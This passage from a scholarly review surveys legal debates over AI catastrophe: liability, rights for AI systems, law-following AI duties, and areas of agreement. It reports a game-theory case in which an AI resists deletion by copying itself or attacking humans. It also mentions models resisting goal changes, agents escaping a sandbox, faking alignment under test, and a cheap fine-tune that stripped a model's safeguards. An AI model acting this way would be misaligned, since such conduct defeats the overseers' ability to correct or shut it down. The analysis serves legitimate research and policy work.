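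Ramakrishnan also thinks that the fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because a company that tests for dangerous behaviour creates documents that a plaintiff may later use against it. Since the public depends on these companies to discover the risks, he calls liability on its own inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

Van der Merwe and colleagues had suggested strict liability as one possible remedy, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. Weil's plan would largely lose that advantage. Its punitive damages, by far the larger sum, would depend on what the developer knew, although its ordinary damages would not. If a developer's own evaluations put the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand, the jury could use that figure to calculate the punitive damages.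 Weil tries to stop developers from avoiding such evaluations by counting what they "reasonably should have" known. But a plaintiff would still find it easier to prove an estimate in the company's files than one the company should have made.

Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to tort doctrine can solve this problem, and that the government or neutral outside experts need the power to check that developers are investigating their systems properly. His position is close to the one he and his co-authors took in 2024, and he disagrees with Weil more about institutions than about the size of the danger.

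### The work that leaves catastrophe out

Ramakrishnan is unusual among mainstream tort scholars in discussing catastrophe at all. The American Law Institute's project on AI liability covers only physical harm, which would include mass death, but its public description does not mention catastrophe. Geistfeld, who leads the project, described its task in a podcast interview as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). Existing law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so the project is unlikely to adopt Weil's boldest idea, which would drop that requirement. The project could take up strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which is already part of existing law.

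The topics in that summary include whether AI is a product or a service, how to divide responsibility between developers and users, and how to prove causation when even the developer can't explain an output. The firm also mentions autonomous agents and cybersecurity as reasons for urgency. These questions would all arise after a catastrophe, but they would also arise after a chatbot gave bad medical advice.

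The people listed on the project page for the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include Calo, Sharkey, Bryan Choi, Goldberg and Zipursky, as well as staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Weil is not listed, but that may mean little, since such lists reflect professional networks as well as opinions. Two people on the list have also published on catastrophic risk: Calo, who has dismissed the extreme version, and Ramakrishnan, who takes it seriously. The institute shares its drafts only with members and participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two have discussed it there.

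Geistfeld's own *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) shows how the omission can affect a conclusion. Geistfeld argues that strict liability for businesses that sell AI would force people to pay for insurance twice. Someone hurt by an AI product usually has health insurance already. If the seller must also insure against the same injury, it passes the cost on in higher prices. Strict liability is then a bad deal for consumers unless the extra safety is worth more than the extra cost.

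Geistfeld's abstract concerns injuries that insurance can compensate. Anyone who thinks strict liability would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe has to count that as a further safety benefit, and even a small reduction could outweigh the cost of a good deal of duplicated insurance. A reader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible can leave Geistfeld's calculation as it is. Weil's near-miss awards don't duplicate health insurance, because no health insurer covers the risk of human extinction.

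Abraham and Sharkey would apply strict liability to some uses of AI and negligence or new legislation to others. Their framework could therefore include a special rule for catastrophic harm, though their abstract doesn't propose one. They treat the availability of insurance as a guide to how much liability is reasonable. Weil, by contrast, thinks companies most need to pay for the risks that nobody will insure.

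Choi, who would hold AI developers to a professional standard, does not appear to have written about catastrophic harm. A professional standard works best when the profession knows what good practice is. If Weil is right that nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe, a developer could follow its peers' best practices and still create a catastrophic risk without being liable for it.

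Campaigners have been quicker than the institute to take up strict liability for catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill, published in July, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause. Its reasoning is close to Weil's, since it compares the risk of an AI-assisted bioweapon to activities the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute also warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. Few developers could absorb it either, so strict liability for the catastrophe itself would mainly deter disasters that a company could afford to pay for, and Weil designed the near-miss awards to deter the larger ones.

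## How have scholars received proposals to give AI systems legal rights or duties?

Weil's plan and its rivals in tort law all make a company pay for harm its AI causes. Salib and Goldstein would welcome stricter laws of that kind, but they expect them to fail once AI systems can act without human oversight. They want the law to deal with the systems directly, starting by giving them rights. The four scholars who propose law-following AI also want the law to address AI systems directly, but by imposing duties on them.

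### The argument for rights

Under current law an AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company can retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein consider a system whose goals only partly match the company's. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will want to switch. The old system can't pursue any goal after deletion, so it has a reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to computers elsewhere. The police and the courts would then side with the company, and the system would have to contend with everyone who might help to shut it down.

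They model this as a game between AIs and humans, in which each can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so even an ordinary shutdown counts as an attack by humans. The payoffs are invented, and only the relationship between them matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
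| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans are going to attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans are going to ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

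The numbers are based on the assumptions that the winner takes resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys part of those resources, and that it is better to strike than to be struck. The game also covers only AIs of moderate power, because people could switch off a weaker system and a far stronger one would have nothing to fear from them.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also test a right not to be deleted, the sort of protection that people worried about AI suffering tend to favour. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. In their example, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and the humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone,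 which would give them 3,000.

This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack pays 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a right against deletion can no longer solve it. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to ignore the AI, and its best response would be to attack. The promise is also hard to believe, because the more generously humans treat the AI, the more they lose.

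Salib and Goldstein favour the rights that make trade possible. An AI with goals needs computing power, which humans own, and humans want things the AI may be good at producing, such as vaccines. Without an enforceable contract, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing in return. A court can enforce a sale of computing time, but not an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because no court would survive a breach. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. The right to sue for torts stops people from getting better terms by threatening to wreck the AI.

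In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. If both sides expect to keep trading, the payoff when both are peaceful rises from 3,000 each to more than 5,000 each, so attacking a peaceful partner is no longer the better choice.

This is less safe than the arithmetic suggests, because the model counts a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but that is true only for very patient traders. If each trade were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series would total 3,000, and attacking would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein could answer that humans and AIs might make billions of trades,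 so the drop in value from one to the next would be tiny.

Even if both sides are patient traders, they may still attack each other, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and it is one reason they would grant rights early, to systems too weak to be dangerous. Granting rights then would show that humans are willing to give something up to cooperate.

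Trade must also stay worthwhile for an AI that is better than people at everything. For this, the article relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone less capable than yourself. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers and save its own computing for work it values more. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would have an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

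Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs broad privacy rights, as well as rights to reproduce or improve themselves. They would attach duties to the rights they grant, such as a ban on buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much closer a breach brought an AI to uncontrollable power, because the breach might not have harmed anyone yet.

### What Salib says happened at the workshops

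Most of what is known about how law faculties received this argument comes from Salib, in Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* on the AXRP podcast. In earlier talks on whether an AI would want to improve itself, Salib spent most of the time trying to persuade law professors that AI systems of the near future might have goals and plan rationally to reach them. The professors did not accept that, so the discussion rarely got as far as his argument about self-improvement.

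He expected the same of the article on rights, and thought it might not find a publisher at all. But when he presented it to the faculty at Fordham in autumn 2024, they went straight to the substance. They asked whether the payoffs in the table were right, whether other plausible numbers would change the result, and how to identify an AI over time so that a court could hold it to its contracts.

Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that they do not resolve how to tell one AI from another. This is a real gap because, unlike a person, an AI system may run as a million copies at once, and its developer may retrain it between the signing of a contract and the first payment. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker. That may be good enough for a model of war and peace, but a bank that lent money to one copy would want to know whether the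 others owed it too.

All this is Salib's own account of his reception. A faculty that invites a speaker is probably already curious, and a professor can debate the payoffs in a model without believing the model is realistic. Salib said that people discussed the idea "conditional on the assumptions" he gave them. When Filan asked whether Fordham might be unusual, Salib pointed to the student editors who had accepted the article and to a talk he gave to business law scholars at Oxford. He guessed that lawyers, though a cautious profession, had noticed that companies kept releasing more capable agents.

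According to Salib, some researchers remained unconvinced. He said the many legal scholars who write about bias in AI are "basically not interested at all in existential risk", and he suspected that social media had taught them to distrust the industry's claims about what its technology will do. The sceptics he met among researchers on catastrophic risk expected superintelligence so soon that changing the law would accomplish nothing.

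### The case against robot rights

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personhood for machines in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), written while the European Union was considering a form of it for robots. They accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, as it does with companies, but objected that people would use such persons to escape liability.

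Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concluded that the difficulty of holding AI systems to account as legal persons outweighed any moral interests that personhood might protect, and they thought those interests very doubtful. Suppose a delivery firm registers each of its robots as a legal person with $10,000 in the bank. A robot injures a child and a court sets the damages at $2 million. If the robot is the only defendant, the family can collect only $10,000, and the firm keeps its profits.

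In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argued that machines can neither have rights nor be denied them, because they lack a lived, bodily existence among others. For the same reason, they rejected the view that robots should be our slaves. They saw machines as things that some people use to oppress others, and argued that the debate over robot rights takes attention away from biased systems, exploited workers, lost privacy, and the people who design and sell the machines.

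The technology-law scholar Frank Pasquale joined Birhane and van Dijk to write *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), which added a legal argument. They wrote that the best precedent for robot rights is corporate rights, and that the main effect of corporate rights has been to increase the power of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

None of these works was aimed at Salib and Goldstein, who started drafting in the summer of 2024. The critics were mostly answering people who thought machines might deserve rights. Salib and Goldstein can fairly reply that they don't claim this, because they propose AI rights as a way to keep people alive.

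That reply addresses the objection about what machines are. Legislators let companies own land without supposing that companies have bodies or feelings, so an AI could hold a bank account without having them either. Salib and Goldstein even advise people who worry about AI suffering to stop basing their case on it. Nobody can yet determine which systems are conscious, and the two scholars think kindness seldom leads people to grant rights that require sacrifice, as factory farming shows.

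The delivery firm can still use its robots to shield itself from liability, whatever the legislature's reason for giving them property. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts can deter it with fines. That could work for a system that wants money for its own purposes, but it would not deter a robot that simply carries out the firm's instructions. Their plan to grant rights early would cover such weak systems. The best argument they can think of against an early grant is that society might find the rights hard to take back, but a firm that used those rights to avoid liability would be a more immediate problem.

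A legislature could solve much of this problem by keeping the developer liable alongside the AI. This would fit the rest of the proposal, since Salib and Goldstein favour holding people accountable for as long as that works. It would work less well for an AI that had been trading on its own account for years and that its developer no longer controlled.

Pasquale and his co-authors' point about corporations is harder to answer, because corporations are the main precedent for the proposal. Salib and Goldstein treat them as proof that people can benefit from giving legal rights to powerful, self-interested entities that are not human. The critics argue that corporations have used their rights to gain power over people. The proposed ban on buying political influence is meant to prevent AIs from doing the same, but anyone who thinks the law has failed to keep corporate money out of politics will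 doubt that it could do better with AIs.

The two sides also disagree about whether there will be anyone to bargain with. If AI systems are only tools of the powerful, as Birhane and van Dijk think, then Salib and Goldstein's model describes the wrong conflict. The real one is between groups of people, and giving a tool its own bank account helps whoever controls the tool. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. Those results, and the OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox in July 2026, make it harder to see AI systems as mere tools. But they don't show that any system has goals stable enough to make it keep a bargain for years, as the model requires.

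### The argument for duties

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that AI agents able to do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer should refuse illegal orders and not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. An agent told to win a contract, for instance, would not bribe the buyer. The law would treat such agents as "legal actors", a new category with duties but no rights.

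The proposal is meant to fill a gap in alignment research. An agent that reliably did what its user intended would still be dangerous if the user were a criminal. Some researchers want to give agents moral values that users cannot override, but O'Keefe and his co-authors would use the law instead. They argue that democratic legislatures have more right than a company to set such limits. They add that the law is written down in recognised sources and is usually more precise than a moral principle, and that courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

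Their case is strongest for AI agents that work for government. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent built only to do what its superior intends has neither motive. An agent that refuses the order prevents the abuse, while lawsuits are a weak check because officials often have legal immunity and the public usually pays their damages. A pardon can also remove the threat of prosecution.

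Salib and Goldstein say their own idea "goes further" than training AI agents to follow the law. Under their proposal, an agent would obey because it could otherwise lose its money or its freedom to trade, which might still work if the training had failed.

Computer scientists have been translating statutes into code for decades, as Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues did in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). People convert each legal rule into formal logic by hand, and a program works out the answer to a question such as whether a child born in Britain is a citizen. The program can show every step of its reasoning, but it can use only the rules that somebody has converted, and it applies them to people's cases rather than to its own conduct.

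A law-following agent would read statutes and judgments as text and apply them to its next action, perhaps by predicting what a court would decide. It could therefore handle laws that nobody has formalised, though its reasoning would be harder to check. Some researchers are trying to combine this method with formalising laws.

### What the critics of law-following AI dispute

In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Katalina Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal part of the proposal because the law already recognises entities with only a few rights and duties, so a legal actor that is less than a full person would not be very new. Hernandez Delgado doubts the technical part because an agent might obey the law during testing and break it once oversight weakened. The paper calls this "performative compliance" and recommends tests designed to catch it, along with monitoring after release.

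This objection is serious because the proposal's main advantage over lawsuits is that it prevents harm in advance. An agent that only appears to follow the law would give regulators false confidence. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that provides some evidence for this worry, showing that models may hide misaligned goals and appear aligned only during tests.

Participants raised more objections at a workshop that LawAI held at the University of Cambridge in August 2025, with more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarised the discussion in the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, published by Lawfare. The 32 authors include Salib, Arbel and Frazier, so this is not an independent account, but they also include several of the critics.

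Thomas Burri, one of those critics, raised the recurring worry that if the law calls an AI agent an actor, people may stop looking at the company that built it. Jack Balkin, a constitutional and internet law scholar at Yale, had made a related point about robots in 2017. The worry is close to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's complaint about electronic persons, but O'Keefe and his co-authors answer it better than Salib and Goldstein do. They say that developers are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that recognising this makes it clearer what developers owe the public. They also want to preserve existing rights to sue the people and companies behind an agent. In any case, a firm could hardly shield itself by telling a victim to collect from an agent that owns nothing.

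Other participants, including Diamantis, thought the proposal gave AI agents too few rights. They argued that if a court is to decide whether an agent broke the law, somebody may have to be able to argue its side, raise a defence and appeal. Diamantis had co-written the attack on electronic persons eight years earlier, but the two positions are compatible, because a right to a fair hearing is much less than a right to own property. The Lawfare proceedings accept the participants' argument ("This seems correct") and leave open which rights an agent would need.

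Participants also worried about too much obedience. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and Zurich scrapped one speed camera after it issued millions in fines. In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues wrote about the risks of automating law enforcement. An agent that refused to let a delivery van stop for one minute in a no-parking zone would be following the law, but not in the way the city council intended. Mistakes could be more serious with autonomous weapons. One that was too cautious might refuse to fire on a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it, while one that was too permissive would kill civilians.

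Someone would also have to decide how the agent interprets the law. Judges disagree about whether to follow a statute's words or its purpose, and a litigant who loses before one judge can often appeal to others. A developer's choice of approach would apply to every copy of the agent. The workshop report asks what such an agent should do when a law balances the interests of consumers and corporations and its wording could favour either.

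Many crimes also depend on what the defendant was thinking. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive. Asked by the organisers how to determine a person's intention, participants split evenly between trying to find out what the person really had in mind and inferring the intention that best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some version of inferring intention from behaviour, though many doubted that machines have mental states at all.

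Some of the lawyers doubted that private companies needed the rule, because they thought courts could hold a company liable for its AI agents much as they do for its employees. Daniel Schwarcz was more sceptical of relying on liability, because insurers would pay many of the claims and had done little to improve their clients' security when they sold cover against hacking. Few participants disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than they deter its human officials. The case for applying the rule to government agents therefore held up better at the workshop than the case for applying it to private ones.

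### Wider uptake, and why duties had an easier time

The idea has since spread beyond the four scholars who proposed it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield, Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues make AI systems' compliance with legal rules one part of a larger research programme. They also suggest that AI systems could use lawyers' methods of interpretation when an instruction is unclear, and that developers could use legal concepts as models for solving problems of trust and cooperation.

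Zittrain, a Harvard professor, is the clearest sign of mainstream interest because he was a leading scholar of internet law long before anyone proposed law-following AI. Hadfield had already written with Kolt and Yoshua Bengio about regulating advanced AI agents, so her participation is weaker evidence of new support. Kolt and O'Keefe, another author, both wrote catastrophic-risk proposals of their own. A scholar could also join this project without believing that AI might end humanity, because an agent that refuses to discriminate illegally against job applicants would serve its aims as well as one that refuses to help build a weapon.

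It is unclear whether duties have met less resistance than rights, because nobody has surveyed a representative group of law professors. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the mood at the Cambridge workshop was optimistic, but LawAI, which Winter directs, ran the workshop, and people who think an idea is absurd seldom attend a three-day discussion of it. Salib reports that rights also found an interested audience.

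The objections are better evidence of how scholars have received these proposals. Bryson, Birhane, Pasquale and their co-authors rejected rights for machines outright. Critics of law-following AI mostly asked which laws an agent should follow, how strictly, and how anyone would know whether it did. Even the Lawfare proceedings, which Salib co-wrote, describe the proposals for private-law rights as "even more radical" than giving agents a few procedural protections.

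Part of the reason is probably that duties require fewer assumptions about the future. An AI agent that handles a company's accounts can break the law long before anyone builds AGI. AI companies already treat the law as one source of values for their systems, and many governments have declared that military AI must comply with the law of war. Duties also leave the AI under its owner's control, so a legislature could adopt them without deciding what a machine may own.

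The danger that O'Keefe and his co-authors stress most is that officials could use obedient AI systems to break the law. Scholars of surveillance and state power already had good reason to fear this, and they can support a remedy without taking a position on whether an AI would attack humanity.

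## Where do the two groups agree?

Scholars who disagree about whether AI could end humanity often ask legislators for similar laws. Four works that name specific legal tools are examples. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* and the essay against half measures by Hartzog and colleagues represent the mainstream. The proposals by Arbel and colleagues and Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) represent scholars who want to use law against catastrophic AI risk.

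Kaminski studies risk regulation, meaning rules that make companies measure and reduce the dangers of a technology, usually before anyone is hurt. By 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States were settling on a mild form of it for AI. Kaminski compared the draft EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law, a bill in Congress, a bill in Washington State and a voluntary framework from a US standards agency. Most rely on companies to assess their own systems. She found few bans, no true licensing, little use of recalls or emergency shutdowns, and no compensation for people injured by AI systems. More broadly, she objects that such rules are designed to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom address whether they should use it at all.

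Kaminski describes the article as mainly diagnostic, so her column in the table lists tools she thinks lawmakers have neglected. The other columns list what the scholars recommend or favour.

| Tool | Kaminski | Hartzog and colleagues | Arbel and colleagues | Kolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compensation for victims, alongside regulation | Lawsuits by individuals; personal liability for executives | Lawsuits as an early warning | Inadequate for catastrophes, which money cannot repair |
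| Licensing | Full or conditional licences | Favourable, with a caveat | Approval before development and before new uses | Private auditors competing under government goals |
| Design rules | Compulsory kill switches | Limits on manipulative design; duties of loyalty and care | Checks on a system's objectives, training and testing | Stronger safeguards against misuse |
| Bans | Rare: at most three of the five laws compared include any | Emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, fully automated hiring and firing | Self-improving AI; possibly voice cloning and deepfakes | Limits on the full public release of advanced systems |
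| Disclosure | Too little reaches the public | Necessary but insufficient | Registries, some of them confidential | Compulsory reporting; protection for whistleblowers |

Licensing is the most striking point of agreement, because it would require more of companies than anything else in the table except a ban. Arbel and colleagues would make a company get approval before it develops a new system or uses one in a new context, and justify the system on grounds such as safety, accuracy and non-discrimination. Hartzog and colleagues write that licensing could be "a powerful correction" to harmful business models, since the company would have to show that its system will not hurt people. Both cite Malgieri and Pasquale for the idea. But when Hartzog and colleagues call for testing before release, they add in a footnote that this is not necessarily an endorsement of licensing.

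Kaminski points to a milder version, the conditional licence, under which a regulator allows a system only in certain circumstances or with promised safeguards. For example, a hospital might get a licence for software that ranks emergency patients on condition that a nurse checks every ranking. If the hospital stopped the checks, the regulator could shut the software down. This kind of licence would also suit a model that can help design viruses, and a regulator might allow its use only in approved laboratories.

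The two groups also distrust self-regulation for similar reasons. Arbel and colleagues call it "woefully inadequate" because a company racing its competitors gains little from being careful. Kolt points out that developers don't bear the cost of harm that is spread across a whole society. Hartzog and colleagues use the phrase "guardrail theater" for ethics codes and advisory boards that have no power to change a product. All three want to make it easier for employees to report dangers. This may be the easiest reform for both groups to support, since one law could protect both an engineer who reports a biased hiring tool and one who reports that a model tried to copy itself to an outside server.

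Disclosure is a weaker point of agreement than the table suggests. Kaminski objects that much of what companies learn about their systems will never reach regulators, experts or the public. Hartzog and colleagues want the law to protect outside researchers who look for abuses in AI systems. Arbel and colleagues want governments to know a lot but the public to know less, because technical details could help others build dangerous systems. Some of the registries they propose would report only to a regulator, and they want courts to be "extremely cautious" about putting details of a model's design, training or even its outputs into public filings. After a lawsuit over a biased lending model, the next plaintiffs would need those details.

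### Whose harm counts

Kolt mainly objects that existing proposals protect individuals and overlook society. The draft EU AI Act treated AI as a product that might injure a consumer. Canada's bill counted only individuals' physical or psychological injuries, property damage and financial losses. Neither approach covers a system that changes the result of an election by nudging millions of voters slightly. Kolt thinks individuals deserve strong protection, but wants regulators to consider institutions too.

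Kaminski explains what regulators can lose when they shift their focus from individuals to society as a whole. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors blamed the carelessness of the safety driver, who had been streaming a video, and brought charges. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

A risk-based account puts more of the blame on Uber, which had cut the safety operators in each car from two to one and disabled Volvo's automatic braking. In Volvo's tests, that braking would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20. Kaminski thinks this account is in many ways more accurate. But it also takes for granted that self-driving cars are coming and that they will kill some people. It relies on averages, which regulators have often based on white men, so it can miss harms to everyone else and let a large benefit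 to society excuse a severe harm to one person.

This problem gets worse when the risk is a catastrophe, because almost any injury to an individual looks small next to a million possible deaths. Suppose a regulator approves a mass surveillance system because it might catch someone building a biological weapon. People the system wrongly flags would struggle to show that their losses outweigh that benefit. A scholar of privacy law has good reason to want a right to sue that doesn't depend on the regulator's calculation.

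Hartzog and colleagues would widen the idea of harm in another direction, through a duty of loyalty. It would forbid companies to use people's data, or design products, in ways that seriously conflict with those people's best interests. The betrayal itself would count as harm, so if a counselling app used a patient's confidences to sell her diet pills, she could sue without proving that she had lost money or fallen ill. American plaintiffs need something like this because federal courts have made it harder to sue over privacy without a concrete injury. The duty would do much less against a catastrophe, though, because it depends on a relationship of trust, and most victims of a pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen would never have used the company's product.

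### Who has to prove it, and how

Hartzog and colleagues agree with Arbel and colleagues that a company should have to justify its system before release. That burden would vary greatly with the kind of system. The maker of a hiring tool can run it on thousands of old applications and compare the results for men and women. No comparable test can show that a highly capable system will never pursue a harmful goal, because, as Arbel and colleagues stress, alignment remains unsolved. A rule requiring proof of harmlessness would be an obstacle for the maker of the hiring tool, but it could amount to a ban on the most advanced models.

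Arbel and colleagues say they don't want to ban AI research. They ask for "sufficient justifications", so a regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Kaminski explains why that decision isn't purely technical. To set safe limits for suspect substances in food, American regulators chose a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies to humans. The number looked scientific, but choosing it was a policy decision. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls presenting policy as science the "science charade". A legal limit on the acceptable chance of a catastrophe would be the same kind of number, and Kaminski's point suggests that elected officials should choose it openly.

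Scholars in both groups are wary of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Hartzog and colleagues want to remove the cost-benefit test from the federal law against unfair trade practices because they think it undervalues human wellbeing. Arbel and colleagues prefer the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, since nobody knows AI's costs or benefits. Kolt keeps cost-benefit analysis but gives worst cases more weight, which still requires estimating them.

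Kolt wants government to get better evidence instead of waiting for companies to supply it. In one example, officials pay members of the public to find flaws in high-risk systems. They randomly assign participants to groups with different rewards to see which works best, then plant a few flaws to see whether anyone catches them. This method would be useful for both kinds of risk because it could find a biased lending model or a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon.

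Kolt's idea for auditors would meet more resistance from the mainstream. Government would set the safety goals, and private auditors would compete for AI companies' business, which Kolt expects to make audits more rigorous. But an auditor that needs a company's business has a reason to be lenient, and Kaminski already criticises the draft EU act for leaving contested decisions to private standards bodies. Kolt also doubts that people can supervise systems that make huge numbers of fast decisions, and wants automated tools to do much of the checking. Requiring human supervision could also make AI services too expensive for people who can't afford a lawyer or a doctor now.

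### The technology or its uses

Scholars in both groups reject the idea that the law should regulate only what people do with AI, and not AI itself. An IBM executive urged Congress to take this approach and regulate only applications, such as software that screens job applicants. Arbel and colleagues call the approach "myopic". Hartzog and colleagues compare it to saying that there are no bad AI systems, only bad users.

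Their reasons differ. Arbel and colleagues argue that developers can't control how others use a general-purpose system after its release. In their opening example, Meta spent an estimated $5 million training a model with safeguards against helping people do harm. The model refused to help someone who said they wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers at MIT then spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards, and the model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But they argue that a law against misuse would do little to deter someone planning mass murder, so they want rules for the people who build and release the model.

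Hartzog and colleagues are more concerned about what a technology does when people use it as intended. Facial recognition makes people easier to watch, which gives power to the watchers even when police follow their guidelines carefully. Maryland's law on police use of facial recognition may have set real limits, but it also made the practice look legitimate. Hartzog and colleagues think legislators should first ask whether the police should have the technology at all.

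The two groups would therefore ban different things. Most of the bans that Hartzog and colleagues want cover particular uses, such as predicting crime or firing workers automatically. Arbel and colleagues focus on what a system can do, such as rewriting its own code or controlling a wide range of physical equipment. Their ban could apply to a laboratory that trained a model to design its own successor and released nothing, but none of the bans that Hartzog and colleagues propose would. Hartzog and colleagues would ban a simple statistical program that a police department bought to predict burglaries, while Arbel and colleagues might only require a licence for it. Arbel and colleagues do list voice cloning and deepfakes as possible targets for a ban, because scammers and harassers can use them so easily.

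Kaminski is less sure that one law can cover all of AI, because the harms depend so much on the setting that a single set of rules will probably be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. But she also criticises the EU's alternative of sorting systems into tiers, because a system that falls just below the threshold may escape regulation entirely.

### Power or loss of control

Hartzog and colleagues see talk of extinction as part of the problem. They call the question of whether AI will wipe out humanity a "red herring" and contrast it with whether particular systems should exist, a question they think legislators avoid. They think warnings about superintelligence, like slogans about innovation, make AI seem inevitable. They quote Hartzog's prediction in *Two AI Truths and a Lie* that if AI does cause existential harm, industry will drive it, while governments help or are "asleep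 at the wheel".

That prediction is closer to the catastrophic-risk proposals than it sounds. Arbel and colleagues also blame companies for spending heavily on new abilities and little on safety. If a system escaped human control, some company would have built it, quite possibly in a hurry. The two groups disagree about what would happen if companies behaved better. Hartzog and colleagues think the main danger comes from people with power over others, so strong enough duties on those people would deal with most of it. Arbel and colleagues fear that even a careful company might lose control of its system, because nobody knows how to align it reliably.

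Arbel and colleagues don't consider a large-scale AI calamity highly likely, and they think an existential catastrophe is even less likely. They call the choice between present and future harms a "false choice" and argue that fear of catastrophe could bring new supporters to AI laws that also protect privacy and prevent discrimination. Their evidence is a study of climate change, in which people who noticed its immediate effects were more likely to change their minds about the problem as a whole. The study supports the idea that present harms can make people worry about distant ones. Their political argument also depends on distant harms making people worry about present ones, and the study is much weaker evidence for that.

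Kaminski argues that regulators should expect rare disasters from AI, even though they can't predict what form these will take. Her argument doesn't rely on superintelligence. She treats AI, together with the people who build and use it, as a complex system, in which many tiny failures occur alongside a few enormous ones. She cites a physicist's comparison in which, if people's heights followed this pattern, nearly everyone would be very short, but nobody would be surprised to see an occasional hundred-foot giant in the street. Kolt starts from a very similar position and cites Kaminski on how hard it is to measure such risks in advance.

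### A catastrophe that mainstream scholars do predict

Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, both law professors at Boston University, make a catastrophic claim of their own in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI systems, as companies now build them, degrade institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, and are likely to destroy them. They say these systems erode expertise, cut short institutions' decision-making, and isolate people from one another.

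Scholars on the other side share much of this fear. Arbel and colleagues list threats to democracy among the risks. Kolt complains that governments and researchers spend far less on protecting democratic institutions than on addressing better-documented harms such as biased algorithms. Kolt also warns that chatbots used by millions could subtly change a society's values. Of the large harms in this debate, the two groups come closest to agreeing about the collapse of institutions.

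Hartzog and Silbey's claim should have to meet the standard that critics apply to predictions of extinction. Calo wanted a plausible path from existing technology to the end of humanity. Bareis and colleagues criticised writers who ignored practical obstacles and attached precise numbers to guesses. Hartzog and Silbey have much better evidence for the early part of their path. Students already hand in essays written by chatbots, and lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented, whereas nobody has yet observed a machine that could defeat humanity.

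The step from damage to destruction is still a forecast. Hartzog and Silbey say "likely" in stating their thesis but give no probability or date, which avoids false precision but makes the forecast hard to disprove. They describe the ability to adapt as institutions' great strength, so their forecast depends on AI disabling that ability before institutions learn to cope. Researchers could test parts of this, for instance by checking whether higher courts overturn more decisions from judges who draft with AI than from judges who don't.

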